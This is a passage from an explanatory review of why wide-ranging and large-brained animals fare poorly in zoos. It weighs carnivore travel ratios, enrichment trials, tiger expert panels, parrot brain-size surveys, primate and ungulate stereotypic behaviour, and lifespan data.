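The last term is a constant. A regression that includes the ratio and home range therefore contains the same information as one that includes daily travel distance and home range, if all of them are on this scale. Among species with equally large ranges, a lower ratio means less daily travel, so finding that low-ratio species pace more is the same as finding that species that travel less each day pace more. Kroshko and colleagues had already seen a trend of this kind, contrary to their prediction. The 2023 result makes sense of that trend but does not independently confirm it, because it comes from an enlarged version of the same database.

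The formula also shows how home range could matter only in relation to daily travel, with no independent effect. If one species has four times the range of another but walks equally far each day, its ratio is half as large, so the model predicts more pacing. If it also walks twice as far each day, the two ratios are equal and the model predicts the same amount of pacing for both. On this account, a panda with a range of 7.6 km² is as much at risk as an animal with 760 km² that walks ten times as far in a day.

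A low ratio does not necessarily indicate an itinerant lifestyle. An animal that settles in a new valley every month will have a low ratio, but so will one that slowly patrols the same boundary and returns to its starting point every month, even though it never relocates and encounters little that is new. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that researchers use tracking data to measure itinerancy more directly, through the number of dens and habitats that animals use in a year, how long they stay in each place and how often they return.

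The measurements are rough. A circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area, so the formula overstates the ratio for animals with long, thin ranges. A strip 9 km long and 1 km wide has a perimeter of 20 km, while a circle of the same area has a perimeter of 10.6 km. Measured daily distances also depend on how often researchers record an animal's position, since infrequent records miss the bends in its path.

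A single figure for a species can also hide large regional differences. Polar bear home ranges vary from 19,400 to 353,557 km² by region, according to *Is stereotypic behaviour in polar bears heterogenous in nature?* At 10 km a day, the ratio would be 0.020 for the smallest range and 0.005 for the largest, and polar bears count as highly itinerant either way. Errors of this size could matter more for the cats that make up most of the sample, if their ratios lie closer together.

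### What follows about space?

Bandeli and colleagues suggest giving captive animals control, novelty and cognitive challenge. They infer that more space in itself, more opportunity to run, and hunting or foraging enrichment will not solve the underlying problem. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

The evidence against lack of running as the explanation is the best, because two analyses failed to find that species which travel further each day in the wild pace more in captivity than others with similar home ranges. The newer analysis found no link even without adjusting for home range size.

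The new analysis adds very little on hunting. The researchers dropped the share of hunted meat because it did not vary with home range, so they never tested it against pacing in this study. They also note that foraging enrichment reduces route-tracing by only about half on average, though that would be a considerable improvement for a zoo with a pacing tiger.

The evidence about space is the most indirect. The team compared the natural ranges of different species, not enclosures of different sizes. They found that cover and feeding enrichment could not explain their results, but they did not check enclosure size in the same way. Research on enclosures gives some support to the idea that space matters, since cheetahs in larger enclosures showed less stereotypic behaviour and the San Diego carnivores lost fewer infants in them. Both findings are also compatible with the itinerant lifestyle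 explanation. A larger enclosure may help because it has room for several distinct places, and an equally large but uniform one may help much less.

The ratio suggests why an enclosure might suit a fox better than a polar bear. The median polar bear enclosure in the 2016 database measured 700 square metres, and a circle of that area has a perimeter of 94 metres. A bear that walked 10 km a day would go round it more than 100 times. Any zoo animal can cover its whole home several times a day, which is roughly how a red fox lives in the wild but very different from how a polar bear does. If the enclosure were ten times larger, the bear would still go round it more than 30 times. This fits the view that modest extra space will not restore a roaming life, but the effect of a vast enclosure is untested because no zoo has one.

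Publicity for the study went further than the evidence. The Royal Society's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Polar bear's nomadic lifestyle makes zoo life a bore*, gives an itinerant lifestyle as "the reason" why species like polar bears are hard to keep well. According to the paper, however, the results cannot definitively identify what frustrates these animals.

### Has anyone tested the idea since?

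Bandeli and colleagues make the testable predictions that coyotes will do well in captivity and that wolves will trace routes more and lose more young. The prediction about wolves losing young is not a new test, because wolves were already in the mortality analysis. They also expect the ratio to predict how many offspring a species produces in zoos better than home range does. Home range had an R² of 0.25 across 15 species.

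If the idea is right, pandas should pace severely. The 2016 database by Kroshko and colleagues lists four pandas with stereotypic behaviour, which spent a median of 4.5% of their time on it, less than half the figure for lions. That is less than the idea predicts, but four animals are too few to count against it. Mason's statement that pandas are prone to pacing could also mean that many of them pace a little.

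No independent team appears to have tested the ratio on a fresh set of carnivores. Ward and colleagues, who published a comparison of 23 species the following year, did not include it. The European Food Safety Authority applied the ratio without testing it in an opinion on fur farming, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. The opinion places the mink among the carnivores that should adapt relatively well to captivity, because it has a small range and a fairly high ratio. Even so, the same passage lists too little floor area and cages that are too low and too simple among the hazards for farmed animals.

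## What does captivity take from an animal that roams?

A species' travel ratio helps to predict how much its members pace, but a zoo that wants to help them also needs to know why they do it. A bear may pace because it wants to move on and cannot, or because growing up in a small, dull place left it with a brain that falls easily into repetition. Each cause would call for different help, even though the pacing would look the same to a visitor.

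### Frustration or impaired development?

Kroshko and colleagues set out both explanations. If frustration is the cause, wide-ranging carnivores have a drive to relocate, and pacing is a thwarted attempt to leave. These carnivores often move on when food runs short, so hunger could trigger the urge to go. Frustration could therefore be the cause even though pacing tends to peak before meals.

On this view roaming is a behavioural need, which means that an animal has a drive to roam even when it doesn't have to roam to meet its physical needs. A polar bear in a zoo may still want to roam when it has all the food it wants. But some animals may travel far without having such a drive. Browning and Veit (2021) point out in *Freedom and Animal Welfare* that a wild territory may be only large enough to provide sufficient food, water and shelter. An animal that roams for this reason might lose the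 urge once keepers provide these things. Browning and Veit treat wide-ranging carnivores as a likely exception because these animals pace even when zoos meet their other needs, but the pacing supports this conclusion only if frustration causes it.

The rival explanation is that confinement impairs the growing brain. Kroshko and colleagues cite studies, including some on guppies and chimpanzees, in which animals raised in captivity had smaller brains, learned less well or persisted longer in useless behaviour than wild-caught members of their species. Wide-ranging carnivores might suffer most, since captivity shrinks their surroundings the most. Browning and Veit caution that the evidence for harm to the brain comes from laboratory animals in barren, stressful cages, and that nobody has comparable data on exotic animals in richer zoo enclosures.

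Kroshko and colleagues expected that if frustration explains the link between home range and pacing, the link would be strongest in animals caught as adults, which used to roam, and weak or absent in animals born in captivity. If impaired development explains it, the link should instead be strongest in captive-born animals, because their brains grew in confinement.

The team could not run this test because it knew the origins of too few animals. Only 12 species had at least five stereotypic animals of known origin, and splitting those animals into wild-caught and captive-born would have made the groups even smaller. For most of these animals, the team also did not know whether their mothers had reared them or how old they were at capture. Age at capture matters because animals caught in infancy can grow up to behave much like captive-born ones.

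Better records might not have settled the question either. The prediction about frustration assumes that an animal misses something it remembers, but if the drive to relocate is inborn, as the idea of a behavioural need implies, a bear born in a zoo could feel it too. A strong link in captive-born animals would therefore fit both frustration and impaired development. A link found only in animals caught as adults would be more informative, because impaired development could not easily explain it.

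The answer affects what zoos should do. If adults pace because they are frustrated, an outlet for their drive might help at once. If they pace because their development was impaired, animals would need better conditions early in life, and adults might keep pacing in even the best enclosure. Bandeli and colleagues note that established stereotypic behaviour is hard to eliminate without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac), so a remedy that fails in adults might still have prevented the problem if introduced earlier. An emulated human copied from an adult would have had a normal upbringing and would remember a wider life, like an animal caught full-grown, so frustration would be the greater worry.

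### Control, novelty and cognitive challenge

An animal driven to relocate may not want distance for its own sake. Bandeli and colleagues identify three things that animals get from roaming but usually lack in an enclosure.

One thing captivity takes is control. A roaming animal decides whether to stay or go, which way to travel and where to settle. If captive animals miss making these decisions, a zoo could link several enclosures, provide several dens and leave the door to the off-exhibit quarters open. It could also let animals work their own showers, heating or lights.

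Captivity may also deprive a roaming animal of novelty. Moving between regions exposes it to unfamiliar things, and staying in one place may bore it. If so, zoos could rotate animals between enclosures, let exhibits change with the seasons, provide interesting views and keep introducing new objects and smells.

Roaming is also cognitively demanding, because an animal has to build a mental map of a large area and learn where and when to find food. Puzzles, training sessions and mazes might replace some of that work.

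Most remedies supply more than one of these things, so a successful trial seldom shows which one helped. Rotating animals between enclosures on the keepers' timetable provides novelty without control, while animals that can use an open door between two familiar enclosures gain control but see little that is new. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting one tiger operate a door between enclosures and having keepers move a second tiger whenever the first chooses to move. Both tigers would get the same changes of surroundings, but only the first would control when they happened.

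Some evidence suggests that animals value control. Browning and Veit describe experiments in which monkeys had a switch that changed the lighting in their enclosure. The monkeys turned dim lights up and bright lights down, as if they cared more about operating the switch than about the result. Rats and mice behaved similarly. Many animals will also work for food when they could get the same food without working. But the monkeys may simply have liked change, in which case the experiments would be evidence that they value novelty. Animals that work for food may be doing it to relieve boredom.

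### What happens when zoos change the enclosure?

Zoos have the most experience with feeding enrichment. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* (Veasey, 2020) reports that 79% of enrichment studies on land carnivores involved food or artificial prey. A 2006 meta-analysis estimated that feeding enrichment cuts route-tracing by about half. The remaining pacing may mean that it doesn't address the underlying cause, but the pacing could also be an old habit, or persist because the enrichment fills only half an hour of a boring day. A reduction in pacing doesn't show that the animal missed hunting, because searching for hidden food also provides novelty and a problem to solve.

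There is much less evidence on remedies that imitate roaming. Bandeli and colleagues cite work on tigers in exhibits that offer choice or rotation, on giant pandas with a choice of enclosures, and on a single pair of polar bears. They report that nobody has yet assessed whether control, novelty or cognitive challenge works best. On providing several dens, they cite only an earlier call by Kroshko and colleagues for experiments on whether wide-ranging carnivores particularly benefit.

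Larger enclosures have had more attention. *Role of Personality in Behavioral Responses to New Environments* describes Asiatic lionesses that moved from an enclosure of 230 square metres at Whipsnade Zoo to one of 1,395 square metres at London Zoo. Stereotypic behaviour fell from 24% of their daytime to 11%. The new enclosure was six times as large, but its novelty and changes in training or enrichment may also have helped. Most of the remaining pacing was along a chain-link fence at the edge of one part of the enclosure. The lionesses may have been trying to leave, or they may have paced there because the edge offers a long, clear path.

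Comparisons between zoos give similar results. *Prevalence and determinants of stereotypic behaviours and physiological stress among tigers* found that tigers in Indian zoos whose enclosures were below the official minimum size showed more stereotypic behaviour than those with more room. Tigers that had the company of other tigers, and those whose keepers had a positive attitude, showed less of it. The study is observational, and zoos that can afford large enclosures may be better in other, unrecorded ways.

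Large enclosures also tend to contain more features. A review, *Welfare Implications for Tigers in Travelling Circuses*, repeats the suggestion that complexity matters more than size. Its most striking evidence is a study in which tigers in naturalistic enclosures, with trees, pools, logs and platforms, spent 0.43% of their time pacing. Three other studies found stereotypic behaviour taking up as much as 12%, 23% and 24% of tigers' time. But these studies observed different animals in different places, and the 23% figure comes from a single zoo in Odisha, India, according to *Reintroduction of Captive Tigers*. Veasey also criticises the study of naturalistic enclosures because it recorded size only as above or below 1,000 square metres, and each feature only as present or absent. Such crude measures can hardly show whether complexity or size reduced pacing.

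### What experts think tigers need

Veasey tried to identify what captivity takes from Amur tigers by asking people who know them. Amur tigers live mainly in the Russian Far East and are the widest-ranging cats, with home ranges that can exceed 2,500 square kilometres, while some Bengal tigers use as little as 16. Clubb and Mason used a single figure of 48 square kilometres for all tigers, so their comparison of species may have understated what an Amur tiger loses in a zoo.

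Twelve panellists from three zoos, a conservation charity and an animal welfare charity met for two days in 2018 at Korkeasaari Zoo in Helsinki. They rated 26 tiger behaviours and mental processes from 1 to 5 on up to 12 criteria, such as how much each contributes to survival in the wild, how strongly tigers are motivated to do it, and what happens when they can't. A formula then combined the ratings into one score for each behaviour or process. The table gives some of these scores.

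| Behaviour or mental process | Score |
|---|---|
| Foraging (looking for food) | 87.0 |
| Walking | 83.0 |
| Exploring | 79.8 |
| Chasing prey | 79.0 |
| Maintaining and marking a territory | 78.6 |
| Making choices | 78.0 |
| Killing prey | 77.2 |
| Stalking prey | 76.8 |
| Problem solving | 70.7 |
| Swimming | 40.6 |
| Bathing | 25.1 |

Veasey concludes that the mental side of a tiger's life matters about as much as hunting and eating. Five mainly mental items averaged 76.3 and five items about catching and eating prey averaged 78.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only five items in each group, a real difference would be easy to miss, so the comparison can't show that the two are equally important. Veasey also writes that the panel ranked hunting behaviours below territorial maintenance and decision making, but chasing prey scored slightly higher than either.

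The top score for foraging isn't evidence for roaming over hunting either, because the panel defined foraging to include both travelling and searching for food. The panel was not an independent check on the carnivore studies, since its first day included a summary of research on captive tigers. Seven of the 12 criteria concern life in the wild, so a high score means that experts think a behaviour matters to wild tigers, which is weaker evidence that captive tigers miss it.

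Veasey's better argument rests on how far captive tigers walk. One study recorded tigers walking up to 19 km in six hours in zoo enclosures, while wild Amur tigers average about 13.5 km a day. Captive mink can pace more than four times as far as wild mink usually travel. Lack of room evidently does not stop these animals from walking. Veasey proposes that small enclosures harm tigers mainly by leaving them little to discover or decide, and that zoos would do more good by giving them more to discover and decide than by making enclosures slightly bigger.

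Veasey suggests a maze of paths between dense hedges, with electronic gates that change the available routes. A tiger might choose between a 2 km journey to a resting platform and a 4 km journey to water, each marked with a different scent. The maze would make a limited area seem much larger than it is. It would also provide control, novelty and cognitive challenge together, so its success would not show which of them tigers need. He has no results from tigers that have used such a maze.

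### Do roaming species benefit most from enrichment?

If wide-ranging animals lack something that enrichment can replace, they might gain more from enrichment than other animals do. There is not yet enough data on carnivores to test this. In a 2024 comparison, Ward and colleagues found that enrichment and age predicted positive behaviour, but natural history did not. Activity and interaction with the surroundings increased with extra enrichment, while activity and play declined with age. The researchers had activity records for 136 animals of 23 species, but interaction records for only 55 animals and play records for only 27 animals of seven species.

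Part of the effect of enrichment is almost true by definition, because handling a puzzle feeder counts as interacting with the surroundings. The trait in the study closest to roaming is the number of habitats a species uses, but it is a poor substitute because a species can occupy many habitats even if each animal spends its whole life in one.

Research on primates offers a more direct test. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, combined 172 articles covering 248 enrichment programmes and 55 species. They gave each outcome that a study measured a score s of 1 if welfare significantly improved, −1 if it significantly worsened and 0 otherwise. The efficacy E of a programme with n outcomes is their average:

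E = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If abnormal behaviour falls, friendly contact rises, activity stays the same and aggression increases, the programme scores (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The average for all species was 0.22, but it varied with the type of enrichment.

| Type of enrichment | Mean efficacy |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 |
| Cognitive tasks | 0.31 |
| Feeding | 0.30 |
| Changes to the enclosure | 0.26 |
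| Social contact | 0.21 |
| Objects such as toys | 0.09 |
| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Interaction with other species | −0.11 |

The top scores in the table give some support to the idea that captive animals need mental work, and the low score for objects suggests that a new toy is a poor substitute. Feeding did about as well as cognitive tasks, though, and feeding devices are often puzzles themselves. The scores count how many outcomes improved, not by how much, so training could score highest by producing many small benefits. Duncan and Pillay also found almost no reports of enrichment worsening welfare, which may mean that researchers seldom publish their failures.

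Neither the largest nor the smallest home range recorded for a species predicted how well enrichment worked. This counts against the idea that wide-ranging primates benefit more from enrichment in general. We can conclude little from it about enrichment that imitates roaming, because Duncan and Pillay did not test whether the effect of home range differed between types of enrichment. If wide-ranging primates gained a lot from a choice of enclosures and nothing from a radio, the analysis would not have shown it.

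### Too little space or too little choice?

Bandeli and colleagues end by asking, as Tidière and colleagues did in 2016, whether an animal born in a zoo experiences its enclosure as a shrunken home range or as a limit on its choices. The distances that captive tigers walk suggest that lack of room to move is not their main problem. Too little choice is a more plausible problem, at least for tigers, but zoo trials have not confirmed it.

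If choice matters, captivity might be bad for animals whatever the conditions. To examine this, Browning and Veit distinguish two ways freedom could be valuable. It has instrumental value if it helps an animal get other things that are good for it, such as suitable food, company or a warm place to lie, and intrinsic value if it is good for the animal in itself. A zoo could in principle make up for a loss of instrumental value by supplying the same goods, but no improvement in conditions could fully make up for a loss of intrinsic value.

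The philosopher Dale Jamieson argues that freedom has intrinsic value. In his thought experiment, an animal would have an equally good life in a zoo and in the wild, and keeping it in the zoo would benefit nobody. Jamieson believes that most people would still think it better for the animal to be free, and infers a moral presumption against captivity.

Browning and Veit reply that people may have this intuition for reasons unrelated to the animal's welfare, such as respect for its dignity or a liking for wild nature. If welfare means how an animal feels, freedom can improve it only by changing those feelings. They accept that animals may enjoy making choices for its own sake and find helplessness unpleasant, but a zoo can provide choices. To value freedom as such, an animal would need some idea of itself as directing its own life, and they think few if any animals other than humans have one.

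They also question how free wild animals are. Rivals, predators and the location of food restrict where an animal can go, and Heini Hediger, a founder of zoo biology, argued that animals that move a lot are often driven to do so by forces they cannot control. This weakens the idea that a polar bear roams by choice, but it doesn't show that the bear would be content to stay in one place. Its ancestors had to travel to eat, so it could have evolved to like travelling.

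Browning and Veit want researchers to settle the matter by measuring welfare in both captive and wild animals, including zoo animals before and after release. If free animals fared better with the same resources and opportunities, freedom itself would be the likely reason. This comparison would be very hard to make, because a released animal gains space, novelty, choice and danger all at once.

The case that autonomy has intrinsic value is stronger for humans, who can form plans for their lives and resent having others overrule them. Browning and Veit discuss the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a happy, successful, but entirely simulated life, with no memory of having entered the machine. Many people would refuse to enter it, even though they would feel content inside. Browning and Veit doubt that this proves human welfare requires autonomy, and they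 think any such lesson would not apply to other animals. But if the people who would refuse are right, a person could feel no frustration in a simulated world and still be missing something that matters.

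## Does a large brain make captivity harder, and does ranging matter in other animals?

If captive animals suffer because they have too little to learn and decide, the most intelligent species should suffer most, whether or not they range widely in the wild. People have often made this argument about great apes, elephants and dolphins. An enclosure where little changes and food arrives in a dish could leave such an animal bored, or frustrated that it has no problems to solve.

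Intelligence could equally protect an animal in captivity. In the wild, large-brained birds cope well with cities and with release into unfamiliar countries, because they readily change their behaviour. A cage is also unfamiliar, so a flexible animal might settle into it sooner than one with fixed habits. If so, small-brained specialists would be the species at risk.

Researchers testing these ideas use relative brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Larger animals have larger brains, so researchers include both brain volume and body mass in the regression, which in effect compares species of similar weight.

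### Parrots with large brains

Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues tested both ideas on parrots in *Nature calls* (2021). People keep about 50 million parrots, roughly as many as live in the wild. Some species cope much better than others in similar homes. Up to 40% of grey parrots chew or pluck their own feathers, while Senegal parrots rarely do.

A 15-month online survey of owners provided data on 1,378 pet birds of 50 species. For each species, the team calculated the share of birds that damaged their feathers, the share with other repetitive beak behaviours, such as biting the cage bars, and the share with repetitive head or body movements, such as pacing. Pet owners seldom breed their birds, so the breeding figures, for 10,255 pairs of 115 species, came from a 1991 census of private American collections. The team calculated chicks hatched per pair per year, adjusting for the number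 of eggs each species naturally lays.

The table gives partial R² for some of the traits tested. This is the share of the variation between species that a trait explains after accounting for the model's other variables, such as body mass or cage type. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Trait of the species | Head and body movements | Feather damage | Other beak behaviour | Chicks hatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
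| Relative brain size | 0.19* | 0.02 | 0.26* | <0.01 |
| New feeding habits seen in the wild | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Number of food types eaten | 0.04 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Share of diet that needs much handling | 0.01 | 0.16* | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Share of diet that needs much searching | 0.02 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 0.03 |

Parrot species with relatively large brains were more prone to pacing and bar-biting. Neither result depended on any single species, and both held across 1,000 versions of the parrot family tree. The full analysis contained 37 tests, about two of which would be significant by chance. If nearly all 50 species had brain data, the result for beak behaviour would survive a strict correction for the number of tests, and the result for head and body movements would just miss it.

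One of the species most at risk was the monk parakeet, which has invaded many places outside its native range. Its flexibility seems to help it live in new places, but evidently doesn't stop it from pacing in captivity.

A different trait predicted feather damage, which was more common in species that naturally eat nuts, tree seeds and insects, foods that need a lot of work with the beak. Parrots fed on pellets may still want to do this work and turn to their own feathers instead. Or they may eat feathers to make up for nutrients or fibre missing from their diet. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and the team had to infer time spent handling food from diet because nobody had measured it for most species.

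The survey relied on volunteers, and owners of birds with problems may have been keener to reply. This bias would exaggerate how common the problems are, but it would create a link with brain size only if it were stronger for large-brained species.

### Are large-brained parrots unhappier or just more repetitive?

Brain size had no detectable effect on hatching. The hatching test covered more than twice as many species as the behavioural tests, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect as strong as the one on bar-biting. Mellor and colleagues nevertheless suspect they missed a real effect, because inbreeding, artificial incubation and badly matched pairs also affect hatching and could mask the influence of stress. They point out that parrots that commonly breed in captivity tend not to be invasive, as one would expect if they had smaller brains, and that birds' brains shrink relative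 to their bodies with domestication. Both are indirect evidence, since domestication changes much else about a bird.

Alternatively, large-brained parrots may be no more stressed than small-brained ones but show stress differently, by repeating movements where other species become apathetic. Mellor and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It weakens conclusions about brain size more than those about home range. As Mason and Kitchenham warned, brains differ in how readily they produce repetitive movements, and this tendency could easily vary with brain size. The parrot study therefore gives good evidence that large-brained species are more repetitive, but weaker evidence that they feel worse.

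If large-brained parrots do feel worse in captivity, one possible reason is boredom, and they may pace and bite the bars to stimulate themselves. They might also try harder to escape. Or a dull cage might impair their developing brains, as some researchers have proposed for wide-ranging carnivores.

Evidence on captivity and brain growth is mixed. Earlier studies found smaller brains in lions and tigers whose families had lived in zoos or reserves for generations. But *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* describes an experiment in which captivity with restricted movement did not shrink the brains of wild boar and, if anything, left them larger than those of free-living boar. A brain of normal size can still work badly, so the experiment doesn't rule out impaired development.

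### Why carnivores gave a different answer

Kroshko and colleagues tested brain size, measured as the volume of the skull cavity, in their 2016 carnivore study. Brain size did not predict total stereotypic behaviour (P = 0.17, about 19 species), route-tracing (P = 0.17, about 17 species) or infant mortality (P = 0.86, about 39 species). The tests were two-tailed because the researchers had no firm expectation about the direction of the effect.

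Large-brained carnivores tended to spend more time on stereotypic behaviour as a whole but less on route-tracing. The two tests used nearly identical data, since the route-tracing figures leave out only sun bears and snow leopards and differ for only three other species, all of them bears. A real relationship should not reverse after such a small change, so both trends are probably noise.

Brain size may still have an effect in carnivores. Each behavioural test included fewer than 20 species, so it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on pacing and similar movements in parrots. The studies also measured different things, since the parrot survey counted how many birds were affected, while the carnivore database recorded how much time affected animals spent on the behaviour. If a large brain makes an animal more likely to start pacing but doesn't affect how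 long it paces, only a count of affected animals would reveal the effect.

*Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing* (Mellor and Mason, 2023), a commentary on comparative welfare research, lists brain size as a rejected risk factor for carnivores. "Unresolved" would be fairer, and Kroshko and colleagues advised retesting their unsupported hypotheses before confidently rejecting them. The test of infant deaths is somewhat more informative because it covered twice as many species. Neither that test nor the study of hatching in parrots found that large-brained species breed less successfully in captivity.

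### Does brain volume measure intelligence?

The case for using brain volume is strongest in birds. A relatively large bird brain usually has a large pallium, a region involved in general cognition. Large-brained birds behave more flexibly in the wild and are more likely to establish themselves when people release them in a new country. These abilities should matter if captivity is boring.

But a bird's intelligence also depends on how densely its brain is packed with neurons. The forebrain of a blue-and-yellow macaw contains more neurons than that of a rhesus monkey, although the monkey's brain is much larger. Brain volume may therefore be a reasonable way to compare parrots with one another, but not to compare a parrot with a monkey.

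It is also unclear whether relative or absolute brain size matters more. Kroshko and colleagues support their use of brain volume with a 2007 paper on primates by Deaner and colleagues, whose title states that overall brain size, not a common measure of relative size, best predicts cognitive ability. If this is also true of carnivores, adjusting for body mass removes some of the variation in intelligence that Kroshko's team wanted to study. Without the adjustment, though, they could not separate the effects of a large brain from those of a large body.

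The parrot study also included the number of times birdwatchers had reported a species trying a new food or feeding technique. Such innovation is closer than brain size to what people mean by intelligence, but it predicted none of the welfare problems. The counts are crude because they depend on how many people watch a species and what they think is worth reporting, and the adjustment for research effort may not fully correct for this. Even so, the result makes it less certain that intelligence explains why brain size predicted bar-biting. Some other feature of large-brained parrots, such as a long period of development, could be responsible.

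### Travel and group size in primates

Pomerantz, Meiri and Terkel (2013) compared pacing and hair-pulling across 24 species of zoo primate. According to Faunalytics' *Reasons For Stereotypical Behavior In Zoo-Housed Primates*, which reprints the study's abstract, half the species paced and three quarters pulled hair. Species that travel further each day in the wild paced more, and species that live in larger groups pulled more hair.

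Daily travel distance predicted pacing in primates and, as Kroshko and colleagues note, this link did not depend on the size of the range. In carnivores, home range predicted pacing, and daily travel added nothing to the prediction. The primate study's abstract describes the species at risk as wide-ranging, which makes the two results look more alike than they are.

The difference between the carnivore and primate findings is hard to reconcile with the idea that pacing reflects an itinerant lifestyle. Suppose that two monkeys each have a circular home range of 1 km², with a perimeter of about 3.5 km. If one travels 1 km a day and the other 3 km, their daily-to-annual travel ratios are 0.28 and 0.85. The carnivore findings suggest that the first monkey should pace more because its ratio is lower, whereas the primate findings suggest that the second should because it travels further.

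Perhaps primates miss moving about, while carnivores miss changing places. The species that travel furthest may also simply be the most active, and active animals may be more likely to pace when confined. The study by Pomerantz and colleagues predates the ratio proposed for carnivores, so it cannot settle the matter. Half the species in it did not pace at all, which leaves only about 12 from which to estimate how much pacing increases with travel.

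They suggest giving zoo primates suitable company and more complex enclosures, which they consider a better remedy than larger enclosures. The advice is sensible, but comparing species by how far they travel in the wild does not directly support it. If anything, a link between pacing and travel might seem to favour larger enclosures.

In *Daily travel distances of zoo housed chimpanzees and gorillas*, Ross and Shender tracked the apes on a computer map of their enclosures. The two species travelled similar distances each day when confined indoors, but chimpanzees tended to increase their travel more than gorillas did when they could also go outside. This shows that space affects how far chimpanzees move, but it doesn't show whether they were worse off indoors.

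The link between hair-pulling and group size suggests that species that live in large groups may suffer more when zoos keep them in small groups. Among parrots, however, species that feed in larger flocks were no more prone to any of the problems in the survey, and if anything they damaged their feathers less. Hair-pulling and feather-plucking seem to have different risk factors, even though they look alike.

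### Diet in hoofed mammals

The best evidence on ungulates, or hoofed mammals, comes from *Risk factors for stereotypic behaviour in captive ungulates* (Lewis, Parker and colleagues, 2022), which combined published figures on how common stereotypic behaviour was in 38 species, including zoo giraffes, stabled horses and farmed pigs. Most comparative studies reduce each species to a single average, but this one also included how the animals behind each figure were housed and fed, so its model could estimate the effects of species and husbandry together.

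Lewis and colleagues did test ranging, and found that neither it nor how active a species is in the wild had a discernible effect on stereotypic behaviour. The clearest predictors concerned food. The behaviour was more common in browsers, which naturally eat leaves and twigs, than in grazers, which eat grass. It was also more common in animals that received pellets or separate meals than in those that could feed whenever they liked.

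Ungulates chew bars and roll their tongues far more often than they pace, which may explain why ranging made no difference. Even in carnivores, the link with home range was much weaker for stereotypic behaviour as a whole than for route-tracing alone. A study in which most of the behaviour is oral could therefore miss an effect of ranging on pacing. But Mellor and Mason suggest that ungulates may seldom pace because most have no strong need to range.

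Ranging could still matter within some ungulate species. Kroshko and colleagues, citing a study of okapis (forest relatives of the giraffe), report that in several species whose males have larger home ranges than females, males also trace routes more in captivity. This is only weak evidence that range is the cause, because males and females differ in many other ways, including their interest in finding mates.

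Few studies compare enclosures as different in size as those in *Factors shaping giraffe behavior in U.S. zoos*, where the largest outdoor enclosure covered 263,043 square metres, 566 times the area of the smallest. Giraffes did not walk more in the larger enclosures, and few other behaviours varied with enclosure size. The researchers did not measure how complex the enclosures were, and they acknowledge that the largest may have had fewer features for their size. So the study can't show what giraffes would do in a very large enclosure that was also varied.

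Promiscuous ungulate species also had more stereotypic behaviour. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that zoos frustrate animals by limiting their access to mates. Mellor and Mason are more cautious, because the sample had no monogamous species for comparison and the data had too many gaps to check whether diet was the real cause.

### What lifespans add

A repetitive habit is easier to dismiss as a quirk of temperament than a shortened life is. In 2016, Tidière and colleagues compared longevity and ageing across mammals and found that the survival benefits of living in a zoo varied between species. This comparison needs care because zoos protect animals from predators and hunger. A small antelope that would probably have been eaten in the wild can gain much more from that protection than an animal with few predators. A large, long-lived mammal might therefore gain few years from captivity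 even if its welfare there was good.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare a species' average lifespan in zoos with the longest life recorded for it. In 2011, Müller and colleagues did this for ruminants, the group that includes cattle, deer and antelopes. Mellor and Mason give some of that study's figures for females.

| Species | Natural diet | Average lifespan in zoos, as a share of the species' maximum (%) |
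|---|---|---|
| Arabian oryx | Grass | 59 |
| Black wildebeest | Grass | 52 |
| Giraffe | Leaves and twigs | 36 |
| Moose | Leaves and twigs | 27 |

A 2013 study by Lemaître and colleagues found that ruminants aged more slowly in zoos than in the wild, but browsers benefited much less than grazers. Zoos often feed browsers grass or lucerne hay, so an unsuitable diet could explain both their shorter lives and their repetitive chewing.

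Mellor and Mason then checked whether species with stereotypic behaviour also die younger. Among 21 ungulates, the seven with reports of such behaviour lived shorter lives in zoos than the other 14. The difference was 7 percentage points of maximum lifespan (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), or about two years for a species that can live 30. The result did not depend on any one species, but they call it provisional because some species were represented by fewer than five animals. It still supports the view that stereotypic behaviour marks species that do badly in captivity, at least among ungulates.

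None of these lifespan results shows that a wide range or a large brain shortens an animal's life in a zoo. Müller and colleagues and Lemaître and colleagues linked lifespan to traits including diet and, in males, the mating system.

### Comparing zoo animals with wild ones

In *What behavior is important behavior?*, Kelly, Freeman and Rose (2025) collected 104 activity budgets, which record how animals divide their time, from 72 studies of wild or zoo animals. They grouped the species by traits such as migration, diet and social life, and calculated how much zoo and wild animals differed in each behaviour.

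They found no abnormal behaviour in the zoo animals of fully migratory species, although they had expected highly migratory species to do poorly in zoos. They concluded that these species adapt well because they are used to varied landscapes. In partly migratory species, zoo animals showed more abnormal behaviour than wild ones, but the estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with no difference.

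If migrants do well in zoos, they are a surprising exception to the pattern in carnivores, but the evidence is thin. The wild and zoo figures usually came from separate studies, so differences in method could be mistaken for effects of captivity. The analysis also did not adjust for how closely the species were related, and most of the confidence intervals include zero.

Some of the published figures also look like errors. The paper gives exactly the same effect and interval for exploration in tortoises and turtles as for foraging in primates, and the sign of the primate figure contradicts the statement that wild primates forage more.

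Kelly and colleagues also classify parrots as adapting poorly to zoos and mention large brains as a possible reason. They did not test brain size, so this does not independently support the pet survey's findings.

### Separating brain size from ranging

The table shows what comparative studies had found in each group by 2023, based on Mellor and Mason's summary.

| Group | Does ranging predict problems? | Does a large brain predict problems? |
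|---|---|---|
| Carnivores | Yes, for route-tracing | Not detected |
| Primates | Yes, for pacing | Not tested |
| Hoofed mammals | Not detected | Not tested |
| Parrots | Not detected | Yes, for pacing and bar-biting |

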